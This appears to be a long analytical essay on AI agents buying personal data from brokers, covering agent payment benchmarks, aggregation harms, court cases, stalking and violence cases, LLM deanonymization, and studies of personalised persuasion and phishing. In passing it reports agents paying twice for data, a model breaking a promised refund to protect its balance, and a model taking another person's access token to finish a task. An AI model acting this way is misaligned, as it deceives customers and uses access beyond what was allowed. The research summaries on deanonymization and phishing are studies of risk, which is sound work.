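When sellers asked for a second payment for data that an agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. This looks like carelessness, because the agents could check their purchase history. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error, so the best current agents can avoid most such mistakes. Each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, which developed the benchmark, also operates the gateway that the researchers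 used to run the models.

The research questions show why receipts aren't enough to identify a wasteful purchase. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches, for a total of $0.03, when asked to find a cryptocurrency investment pool that met certain requirements. Sol scored 100 out of 100, while Luna reported that no suitable pool existed and scored zero.

Data also cost much less than running some of the models. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data, while the computing cost $2.20. A $0.22 people search would have added a tenth to that cost. An agent trying to save money might therefore buy a record rather than spend more on computing to decide whether it needs one.

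Other experiments give agents a business to run. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents run coffee farms, roasters and shops for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximise its own net income. Under such a goal, harm to outsiders matters only if it affects profits. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based system. Poor business judgement could therefore explain some unnecessary purchases.

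*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2 as a year-long vending simulation with adversarial suppliers. In February 2026, the AI testing company Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The model promised a simulated customer a refund, then kept the money to protect that balance. The problem was closer to a badly specified goal than to carelessness.

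In 2025, Anthropic also worked with Andon Labs to let a Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's account, the model sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts. The account doesn't mention the model buying data about customers.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain some evidence about agents gathering resources other than personal data. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the model finding and using another person's access token when it lacked the login for a task. The model took the token without permission, but it did so to finish the task.

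None of these results shows an agent buying or stockpiling personal data, but they are weak evidence that agents wouldn't. The sellers in Chen and colleagues' study offered goods such as share prices and company filings, and an agent stocking a vending machine has little use for personal data such as home addresses. PrivacyPeek found agents taking personal data they didn't need, but the data was free and the tasks were separate, so it couldn't show whether agents would pay for data or save it for later.

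### Whether this is just ordinary over-collection

A sceptic could say that none of this requires a theory of power-seeking. Companies have bought more personal data than they need for decades because it is cheap and might increase sales. If a sales manager's agent does the same, it is probably because it has a sales target and a budget. Ideas such as data minimisation already describe the problem, and talk of AI "drives" could distract people from a badly written instruction.

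This is probably the right explanation for most purchases that today's agents would make. The calculation with the $2 harm requires only an agent that follows its instructions and a goal that leaves someone out. But ordinary over-collection is also evidence for the weak form of instrumental convergence. Insurers, banks and a car manufacturer all buy the same kind of profile from Acxiom, although their aims differ and none of them needs to want power over humanity to do so.

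The sceptical view also leaves out habits an agent might acquire in training. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that earned higher scores in training whenever it looked up more information could learn to collect records even when they didn't help its principal. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why the key-collecting agent's behaviour is a mistake. That makes the crudest version of this habit unlikely, but Sonnet 5.5 could presumably have explained why nobody should pay twice for the same data, so being able to explain a mistake may not be enough to prevent it.

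When a company collects more personal data than it needs, someone there can usually notice, because an employee has to sign the broker's contract and a manager sees the bill. An agent can spend a few leftover dollars on records without involving either of them, and its principal may see only that the task was finished under budget.

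## What changes when many records are combined

The harm from looking up a record depends on what other records someone has about the same person. The calculation with the invented $2 of expected harm left this out because it assumed every lookup was equally harmful. Suppose a job history shows that Dana Ruiz is a nurse who works nights, and a people-search record gives her address and suggests that she lives alone. Either record is fairly harmless by itself, but someone who has both knows when her house is likely to be empty.

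Aggregation is harm that arises from joining records that are each harmless or public on their own. The law professor Daniel Solove made it a separate category in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2005), where he uses the word for collecting separate facts about someone in one place. According to a passage reproduced on a wiki page of the same name by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, a single fact "is not very telling", but the pieces together "begin to form a portrait of a person".

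### If one lookup is lawful, are a thousand?

Repeating a lawful act can make it unlawful. Stalking statutes commonly punish a course of conduct made up of acts, such as phoning someone or waiting outside an office, that would be lawful if they happened once. The Justice Department's rule on foreign buyers mostly applies above a certain volume. Still, no general US law stops someone from buying a thousand people-search records. An agent that reasons that a thousand lookups must be lawful because one is will therefore often be right about the law, but this reasoning is a poor guide to what the agent should do.

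An alumni association that wants to update its mailing list could use 1,000 lookups to buy one address for each of 1,000 former students. The risk to each student is about the same as if the association had looked up nobody else, so the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of lookups. A man could also use 1,000 lookups to buy facts about his former wife. Solove's account is strongest in this second case, because each new fact can make the earlier ones more revealing.

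The account gives no number of records that make a portrait, and probably no number would work. Two records were enough in Dana Ruiz's case, whereas six brokers' guesses at her age would add almost nothing. A better test is what the next record would reveal to someone who already has the others. An agent can apply that test only if it knows what its principal already has from other sources, such as a customer database or personal history with the person.

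### What the Supreme Court has said

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this idea in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists wanted the FBI's summary of a man's criminal record, much of which was already public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court let the FBI withhold the summary because the effort of finding the scattered originals had given the man some "practical obscurity".

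In the better-known decision, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered 12,898 records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been over 127 days. Prosecutors had obtained them while investigating a series of robberies. A single record could place the phone only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. But the Court found that the records together gave an "all-encompassing record of the holder's whereabouts", which could reveal his family, political, religious and sexual associations. It held that the government generally needs a warrant to get such records, even when a phone company already holds them.

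Much of the reasoning was about the difficulty and expense of surveillance. Before phones, following a suspect for weeks was so hard and expensive that police rarely did it, and people could reasonably expect that it wasn't happening to them. Phone records made the same surveillance "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient". People whose addresses have always been in county property records could object on similar grounds to an agent that finds those addresses for $0.22.

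*Carpenter* doesn't help them legally, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not a sales manager. The Court also called its decision narrow and left in place the older rule that people have no constitutional privacy in the bank records and dialled numbers they give to companies. In a dissent reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, Justice Kennedy objected that the government could still get records of every credit card purchase and phone call a person made over months or years. If the majority had been protecting people from aggregation in general, those records should have been covered too.

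The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) makes it even harder to read *Carpenter* as a rule about quantity. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained only two hours of a suspect's location history from Google, and the government argued that so short a period revealed little. The Court disagreed, partly because even one trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer is private, and partly because constitutional protection applies even when the police have collected little data. It also pointed out that the police could choose which two hours they wanted from a database of everyone's movements. A broker's customer has a similar advantage, since a single cheap record comes from a file that covers most of the population.

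*Chatrie* also identifies a practical problem with numerical limits. The Court asked whether police who could freely take six hours of data could take 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30, and whether state and federal investigators could each take six hours. A cap of three records per person per day raises similar questions, such as whether an agent could buy three records just before midnight and three more just after, and whether a second wallet or a second agent would get its own allowance.

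### The price of 10,000 files

Suppose a buyer pays for four lookups on each person: a search to find the right individual, an enrichment, a contact recovery and an address record. If the search costs two cents, the four together cost about $0.71 a person at Merit's earlier 2026 prices, or about $7,100 for 10,000 people. With the later, cheaper Whitepages listing, the cost falls to $0.49 a person, or $4,900 for 10,000 people. These estimates hold only if every lookup succeeds the first time and no seller limits the volume.

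They also leave out the cost of running the agent, which could easily be larger than the price of the data. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 used $2.20 of computing per research question. At that rate, computing for 10,000 files would cost $22,000, about three times the earlier price of the data. Doubling the price of every record would then raise the total by only about a quarter, from $29,100 to $36,200. A cheaper model would lower the total and make the price of data a larger share of it.

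Errors also accumulate when records are combined. If each of the four results had a 95% chance of describing the right person, and the errors were independent, only about 81% of the files would be entirely about that person. The other 1,900 or so would include details about someone else, perhaps a stranger with the same name. The 95% figure is hypothetical, but the files that volunteers got from Acxiom give little reason to expect much higher accuracy.

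### What Duke researchers bought in 2023

Bulk personal data was already cheap before AI agents could buy it. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) spent a year at Duke University investigating what data a stranger could buy about American soldiers. The US Military Academy funded the work. They searched 533 brokers' websites for terms such as "military" and "veteran", contacted 12 brokers, and bought data from three. They made some purchases through a US web domain and others through a .asia domain with a Singapore IP address.

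Six of their eight purchases show the range:

| Seller and buyer's domain | Records | Price each | Some of the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3, US | 15,000 | About $0.22 | Contact details and 15 health conditions |
| Broker 4, US | 5,000 | $0.125 | Home addresses, emails, mobile numbers |
| Broker 6, US | 4,951 | $0.213 | Home addresses, politics, religion, net worth, credit rating |
| Broker 3, .asia | 5,000 | $0.32 | Home addresses, emails, mobile numbers |
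| Broker 4, .asia | 5,000 | $0.12 | Home addresses, marital status, interest in gambling |
| Broker 6, .asia | 5,048 | $0.25 | Home addresses, religion, net worth, children's ages |

At the reported prices, all eight came to about 50,000 records for roughly $10,400. Broker 6 had already combined a person's address, religion and finances before the sale. An agent could get this combined data in one purchase, so a limit based only on the number of purchases would not account for the combining. A limit has to consider what a record contains as well as how many records the agent buys.

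The brokers' checks varied widely. Two brokers refused to sell because the team had no website and wasn't a "verified" company. Another said it wouldn't sell location data around military sites. Broker 4 said it would have to verify the team's identity unless they paid by wire transfer, so they paid by wire and received the data. Two others wanted a non-disclosure agreement, which would have done more to protect the brokers' confidential information than the soldiers' data.

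Sherman and colleagues chose the 12 brokers for their relevance, so three sales out of 12 isn't an estimate of how the industry behaves. The team kept the data secure, and the purchases didn't harm anyone. The purchases show that a buyer with a few hundred dollars could get the records in 2023, before Congress and the Justice Department restricted sales to some foreign buyers. They aren't evidence that a hostile government has used such records against a soldier.

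### Violence and stalking

The evidence of physical harm comes from individual cases. The 1999 killing of Amy Boyer is one of the clearest, because court records show what her killer, Liam Youens, bought. Over about six weeks, he ordered her date of birth, Social Security number, home address and workplace from Docusearch, and paid $109 for the workplace alone. Anyone who had looked at all the orders together might have wondered why he wanted this information about one woman.

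In July 2020 a man went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, shot her husband and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl. Sherman and colleagues write that he had obtained information about her online, but they don't say a broker supplied it. Salas later said he had a complete dossier on her family. Congress responded in 2022 with a law, named after her son, that lets federal judges have some of their personal information withdrawn from sale.

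People-search services figure more directly in the 2025 attacks on Minnesota politicians, which California legislators cited in support of AB 883. According to an FBI affidavit, the suspect's notebooks listed 11 services for finding people's addresses and included state representative Melissa Hortman's home address next to her name. She and her husband were killed there. The affidavit doesn't establish which service, if any, supplied the address.

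*Data Brokers*, by the American privacy group EPIC, describes how survivors of domestic violence may avoid taking a new job, renting a home or seeking legal help, because each would create a record that a broker could sell to the person they escaped. EPIC gives no figures for how often this happens.

These cases support limits on buying addresses more strongly than limits on aggregation. A violent person who already knows whom to attack may need only one record, and an agent that refused to build dossiers could still get it for him. Aggregation matters more when the buyer needs several facts to find the right person, as Youens did, or wants addresses for a whole list of targets.

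### The $20.9 billion estimate

The Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026) estimates that identity theft following four breaches at data brokers cost American consumers $20.9 billion. The headline of The Markup's article on the estimate, *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026), credits Congress, but the estimate came from the committee's Democratic minority.

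The method is simple enough to follow with the 2017 breach at Equifax:

1. The breach exposed the data of 147 million Americans.
2. In a 2016 survey, 31.7% of people notified of a breach had experienced fraud that year. Applied to Equifax, this gives about 47 million victims. For later breaches, staff reduced the rate by 10% a year.
3. Government surveys suggest that between 58% and 69% of identity theft victims lose money, which leaves 27 to 32 million people.
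4. At the median loss of $200, they lost between $5.4 billion and $6.4 billion.

The survey is the weakest step because fraud in the same year as a breach didn't necessarily result from it, and the method doesn't subtract the fraud that would have happened anyway. The four breaches add up to about 651 million exposed people, nearly twice the US population, so the estimate must count many people more than once. But using the median loss lowers the estimate, because a few victims lose far more than $200, and the committee's staff think the true total is probably higher. The figure is best read as a rough sign that the losses run to billions of dollars.

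It also measures theft from brokers, not sales by them. The Joint Economic Committee Minority does mention that in 2021 several brokers agreed to pay nearly $200 million to resolve charges that they had knowingly sold vulnerable people's data to scammers. But the breaches may be the more relevant warning for an agent's principal, because someone who keeps 10,000 combined files on an office computer has created a small broker's database, probably without a broker's security staff.

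### Identifying people from scattered text

A broker's record starts with a name. Many people write online under a pseudonym, and until recently most of them were protected because connecting a pseudonym to a name took so much work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can now do that work.

Researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could check because the users had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web access who each person was. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and declined to answer in most of the others. About 90% of the names it gave were right, and each profile cost $1 to $4.

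The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews from a set that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication to protect the scientists who took part. They judged that the agent correctly identified nine scientists and got two wrong, but they had no answer key and checked the matches by hand. In a larger matching test, an AI-based method found 45.1% of the right LinkedIn profiles while keeping 99% of its answers correct. A method adapted from earlier research found 0.1%.

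Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News users were easier to identify than most pseudonymous people, since anyone who links a LinkedIn profile isn't trying hard to hide. The 67% is therefore probably too high for a careful whistleblower. The researchers expect the rate of wrong answers to carry over better to real cases. Some people could therefore still be wrongly named, and an agent might then buy their addresses.

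A buyer could therefore in some cases get both an identification and the four-part file for $5 or less. The forum posts were public, and the address may have been too. The person loses the separation between the posts and the address, which no single post or record would have removed.

### Whether people could always do this

Human investigators have long compiled files on people, and Acxiom has joined data on most American adults without AI agents. Lermen and colleagues accept much of this objection. They argue that language models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is in cost.

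For a bulk buyer, the price of data has hardly changed. In 2023, Duke's researchers paid less for data on each soldier than an agent now pays for most Whitepages bundles. An agent saves more on labour. If a person took half an hour to gather and reconcile the four results for each file, 10,000 files would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. At $20 an hour, that work would cost $100,000, compared with $22,000 for the agent's computing in the earlier example. Several agents working at once could also finish much sooner.

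Fewer people would notice the file being compiled, too. The Duke team had to talk to salespeople, some of whom refused. An employee told to compile a file on a colleague's former wife might ask what it was for. If an agent can buy the records itself, it's possible that nobody reads the file until it is complete. Software can keep a running count of what it has bought about each person more reliably than a busy employee can, but only if someone builds that check.

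Any estimate of the resulting harm is still conjecture. No study has measured whether agents lead people to compile more files, and Merit's modest sales don't suggest a surge in demand. Lower costs may matter least to the most dangerous buyers. Youens was willing to pay $109 for one workplace address, and would presumably have paid more. Lower costs could matter more to people with a passing grudge or idle curiosity, who would never have hired an investigator but might type one sentence to an agent.

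## Whether bought profiles make an agent more persuasive

A cheap profile might also help an agent with personalised persuasion, which means matching the content or style of a message to its reader. For example, a charity's agent could write one appeal for a retired churchgoer and another for a student who isn't religious. At $0.05 a profile, an agent could try this on thousands of people for a few hundred dollars.

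It's easy to run together three claims about this:

- **The model is persuasive.** It can change people's minds even if it knows nothing about them.
- **Fitting helps.** A message written for one person works better on that person than a good general message.
- **Bought data helps.** A fitted message still works better when the facts about the person come from a broker, including any mistakes.

Whether buying a profile helps an agent depends on the claim about bought data, but nearly all the research is about the other two claims.

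### Experiments with older models

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personalities, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". Participants said which ad in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test. Extraverts tended to prefer the extravert's ad. Preference for it was 0.40 standard deviations stronger for each additional standard deviation of extraversion. In a repeat with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. Telling participants that an AI had fitted the ads to different personalities made no significant difference.

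The last study came closest to what an agent would do. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people using their own earlier test results. Those who first saw an ad tailored to them for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a general ad. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the gap was $58. For Nike sneakers, the gain was about $5 and not statistically significant. Nobody bought anything in the study. Across all the studies, 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

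In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no clear overall advantage in fitting messages to a reader's profile rather than using general ones. They showed 8,587 Americans either a GPT-4 message of about 200 words on one of four political issues or no message. General messages raised agreement by 6.20 percentage points and fitted messages by 4.83, a difference that could easily be chance. On sanctions against China, fitted messages were clearly less persuasive than general ones (7.29 points against 11.94). Messages fitted to the wrong attributes raised agreement by only 3.12 points overall.

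More data didn't detectably help either. GPT-4 received between one and nine facts about each person, and each extra fact added a statistically insignificant 0.13 points. Hackenburg and Margetts had chosen facts such as age, religion and party partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that the result didn't rule out AI benefiting from personalisation, and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage.

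#### The 81.2% figure

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side afterwards were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

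That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 with the information had 48.7% higher odds than GPT-4 without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The original paper called this difference significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected result (P = 0.07) is compatible with a large benefit from the profile and with none. Human debaters who received the same information did no better than those who didn't.

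The larger number is still cited as a measure of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, describes 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It also wrongly says there is a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

### Larger studies and newer models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of how much personalisation adds to persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point.

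Other changes affected persuasiveness much more than personal data did. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, added 2.29 points, about five times the gain from personal data. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which suggests that a rule about truthfulness would restrain a persuasive agent more than a rule about profiles.

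Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a general one.

A chatbot can be persuasive without a profile of the person it is talking to. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, chatbots without such profiles raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the video lasted at most a minute and the median conversation ran to seven turns.

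*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured real but tiny donations. Each participant read one post for each of six cancer charities, then could divide a $0.10 bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 or a human wrote each post, either for a general audience or to fit the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment (658 people), fitted posts raised no more than general ones. In the second (642 people), a fitted post raised 13.7% of the bonus on average and a general post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

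The table compares fitted messages with general ones from the same kind of writer. Caffier and colleagues' figures combine human and AI posts.

| Study | People | Personal data | Outcome | Gain from fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome trip | 297 | Personality test | Stated willingness to pay | $117 |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | 297 | Personality test | Stated willingness to pay | Not significant |
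| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine demographic and political facts | Agreement | Not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic and political facts | Agreement after a debate | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Views on the issue, sometimes with demographics | Agreement | 0.43 points |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | 658 | Four demographic facts | Donations | Not significant |
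| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 642 | Four demographic facts | Donations | 2.6% of the bonus |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. People can find a message more persuasive without changing their minds or spending money. Matz and colleagues got stronger results for ratings than for willingness to pay, and in a preregistered study of 320 people only the ratings improved significantly. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings, which people gave to real Facebook ads that matched their personality to varying degrees. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donations.

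Fitting a message to a profile also looks more effective when the general message it is compared with is weak. For the general ad about the Rome trip, Matz and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT to write a short ad. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible, which left less room for a profile to improve the message.

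A bought profile may be worth even less when the agent can talk with the person. If a voter says she opposes a tax because of her small business, that is more useful than her age, and nobody had to buy it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than reading a message it had written, a difference nearly seven times the average gain from personalisation. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, so the advantage may depend on how the conversation works.

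How much a profile helps probably also depends on the subject of the message. An ad for Rome can offer nightlife to one person and museums to another, but an ad for sneakers has less to vary. Matz and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results, along with people taking more care over expensive purchases. A salesperson might therefore gain more from a profile than a political campaign would, but the evidence is a single study of two products.

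### What happens when the profile comes from a broker

None of these experiments used broker data. Participants supplied the facts themselves, usually minutes before they read the message. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each person's written explanation of their view on the issue. Brokers rarely sell anything that relevant. Minerva's profiles don't list extraversion, for example, so an agent copying the Rome experiment would have to guess the trait from other data.

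*Cybercasing 2.0* (2018) used bought records in two experiments meant to draw attention to criminal uses of broker data. But the experiments predate the language models discussed here, so they can't show whether bought data makes such models more persuasive.

#### How accurate the data is

Small studies keep finding errors in personal profiles. *What do they know about me?* (2015) found many inaccuracies in eight people's behavioural profiles from three companies. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) reports that predictions from four brokers included several age ranges for the same person or contradictory interests. Two brokers wrongly predicted that a researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish.

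Some errors arise during the sale. For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers filled in online forms as invented consumers, then bought the resulting sales leads. One company, QuoteWizard, sold heights and weights that its form never asked for. It may have bought them from another broker or inserted placeholder values. Sold records also sometimes gave only the top of a range the consumer had selected.

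These studies are consistent with the errors that volunteers found in their Acxiom files, so it isn't safe to assume that a bought profile works as well as a questionnaire. The studies don't provide an error rate for the industry.

#### When a wrong profile is worse than none

A message tailored to the wrong person can be less persuasive than a general one. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-4.5's posts scored 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness when they were wrongly tailored, 4.94 when they were general and 4.93 when they were correctly tailored. Judged on those ratings, an agent would gain nothing from a correct profile and would be less persuasive with a wrong one.

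Where a correct fit does help, a simple calculation shows how accurate the data must be:

Break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong fit ÷ (gain from a correct fit + loss from a wrong fit)

In the same experiment, correctly fitted posts gained 2.6% of the donation bonus compared with a general post, and wrongly fitted ones lost 0.1%. Fitted posts would therefore do better on average if the data were right more than about 4% of the time. For political messages, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of 0.43 points from fitting, while Hackenburg and Margetts found that wrongly fitted messages did 3.08 points worse than general ones. If these figures are used as the gain and loss, the data would have to be right more than about 88% of the time.

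The political figure is rough because it combines a gain from conversations with a loss from single messages. It also treats a profile as wholly right or wholly wrong, though real profiles are usually a mixture. But with data that was right three-quarters of the time, the charity should buy profiles and the campaign shouldn't. An agent would need to know both its broker's accuracy and the harm from a mistake before it could tell which situation it was in.

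### Phishing

Fraud needs separate treatment because fraudsters use personal details differently. The sender of a phishing email poses as someone trustworthy to get a click or information. Details about the recipient help the sender look genuine, even if they don't make an argument more persuasive.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers, whom they had recruited mainly around universities and had told only to expect targeted marketing. The results were:

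- 12% clicked a link in an ordinary spam email.
- 54% clicked in an email by human experts.
- 54% clicked in emails that AI wrote automatically.
- 56% clicked in AI emails that a person had helped with.

The AI emails used a detailed profile of each recipient, while the experts sent one email to their whole group, based on a few shared facts. The AI emails didn't get more clicks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, since the writers differed too. Each group also had only about 25 people, so a single click moved the rate by four points. The profiles came from public web pages, not brokers, and were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, mostly because it saves labour.

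In a newer experiment, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026, *Engineered Persuasion*) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of information about them. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses when the email mentioned only their workplace, and in 43.0% when GPT-4o was also given their name, job, responsibilities, a colleague's name and a shared project. With just the workplace, name and job title, the share was 36.4%, not clearly different from the result for workplace alone.

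Brokers readily sell names and job titles but are less likely to know about a current project, so this is weak evidence that bought records would help much. Wrong details also made people suspicious. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because they didn't use any. The participants knew the emails were simulated, so the percentages don't predict clicks in a real inbox. Francia and colleagues cite a field trial with around 7,700 recipients as the closest real-world comparison, but its personal details also came from web searches.

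An agent should refuse to help with fraud whether or not it needs to buy anything, so a purchase limit matters mainly when the agent can't tell that it is helping with fraud. For example, its principal might ask only for a list of employees and write the emails elsewhere. In that case the email addresses may be more useful to the fraudster than the rest of the profile, since even a generic phishing email needs an address.

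### Individual prices and negotiation

A seller can profit from personal data without persuading anyone. If a car dealer's agent learns that one customer would pay up to $20,000 for a car and another up to $18,000 for the same car, it can quote them different prices. Economists call these limits reservation prices.

The evidence that personal data helps sellers set individual prices is stronger than the evidence that it helps with persuasion. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that setting individual prices with machine learning substantially raises sellers' profits, with mixed effects on consumers. It also cites Shiller's 2020 finding that browsing histories alone are very good for estimating the most a buyer will pay. A Federal Trade Commission study cited in *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) indicated that companies use a wide range of personal data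 to set individual prices.

However, a $0.05 profile differs from a browsing history. Minerva's income estimate might suggest that a customer can afford a higher price, but many rich people bargain hard. If the estimate is wrong, the dealer may quote too much and lose the sale. Nobody appears to have tested how well the records that agents can now buy predict what a person will pay.

The other side's agent may also give the information away. *When Agents Shop for You* argues that a shopping agent can reveal how much its user is willing to pay just by acting faithfully on the user's preferences, even if the seller has no data about the user. Similarly, Meta's Muse told a buyer that Matt Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. A negotiator who already knew Robb's real minimum could have saved money without making a good argument. But that is one incident, and no experiment seems to have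 given a negotiating agent a bought profile of the person it was bargaining with.

### From persuasion to a purchase limit

The following argument for stopping agents from buying profiles for persuasion is a reconstruction, and none of the researchers above makes it in this form.

1. AI agents can change what people believe or do.
2. They do it better when they fit the message to the person.
3. Data from brokers is accurate and relevant enough to provide that fit.
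4. The agent couldn't get the same advantage without buying the data.
5. The extra persuasion does enough harm to justify blocking the purchase.

The evidence that models can persuade people is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that at least 36% of the change in opinion from talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. The evidence that tailoring messages to each person makes them more persuasive is weaker, but it still points to a small average benefit.

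The claim about broker data has the least support, because nobody has tested it with a current language model. The experiments used better data than brokers usually sell, and the known errors in broker data suggest that a bought profile would do worse. Researchers could test this fairly easily by getting participants' consent, buying their profiles, and comparing messages based on those profiles with messages based on the participants' own answers and with good general messages. Until someone does this, a developer can't honestly say that a ban on buying profiles would make its agent much less persuasive.

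An agent also probably does not need to buy the data. Heiding and colleagues' tool found useful details on public websites, and an agent in a conversation can ask the person directly. Buying matters more when the agent can send only one message to a stranger with little online presence, though a broker may also have little data on that person.

Whether the extra persuasion is harmful depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. The same technique could raise money for cancer research or sell a holiday to someone who can't afford it. A campaign could buy a million Minerva profiles for $50,000, so a supporter of the limit could argue that small effects matter at scale. But 0.43 points is an average movement on a 100-point scale of agreement, so it doesn't translate to 4,300 extra votes per million people. The campaign could also expect to gain more by telling its model to use more facts,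 which costs almost nothing and which a purchase limit wouldn't prevent.

I think the better argument for a limit is that bought data helps an agent choose whom to contact. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) argues that broker data lets businesses target a consumer's particular vulnerabilities. The persuasion experiments can't rule this out, because researchers assigned messages at random and mostly reported averages. They didn't seek out people who were unusually easy to exploit, as a scammer would. Brokers do sell information that could help find them. One file that Duke's researchers bought listed soldiers' interest in gambling. An online casino's agent could buy a list like that and send everyone on it the same ad. A rule against buying the list would make sense even if tailoring messages to each person didn't work.

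## Which purchases to allow: four rules tested on cases

A rule against buying lists of gamblers would cover only a small share of the purchases an agent might make. Developers also need a rule for everyday requests, such as finding a cousin or checking a prospective tenant. There are four main candidates:

- **The lawful-purchase rule:** an agent may buy any record that its principal could lawfully buy for the same purpose.
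- **The approval rule:** an agent may buy a record about a named person only after its principal approves that particular purchase.
- **The necessity rule:** an agent may buy only the fields its task needs, for a purpose it can state truthfully, and only if that purpose justifies the likely effect on the data subject.
- **The ban:** an agent may not buy personal data about anyone except its principal.

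The approval and necessity rules also require the purchase to be lawful. All four rules were devised for this analysis. Regulators, scholars and developers have proposed parts of them, but nobody appears to have proposed any of the four for agents that buy from data brokers.

### The case for each rule

Legislators have already decided which records people may buy, and a developer that adds its own limits overrides those decisions for everyone who uses its agent. The lawful-purchase rule avoids this and allows useful purchases. Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) mostly criticises brokers, but it lists public health research, fraud detection and identity checks among the beneficial or benign uses of their data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank founded by a law firm, accepts that brokers' profiles can enable discrimination but says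 such abuses don't represent the whole industry. Stopping an agent from buying a phone number may also achieve little if its user can lawfully buy the number on a website in five minutes.

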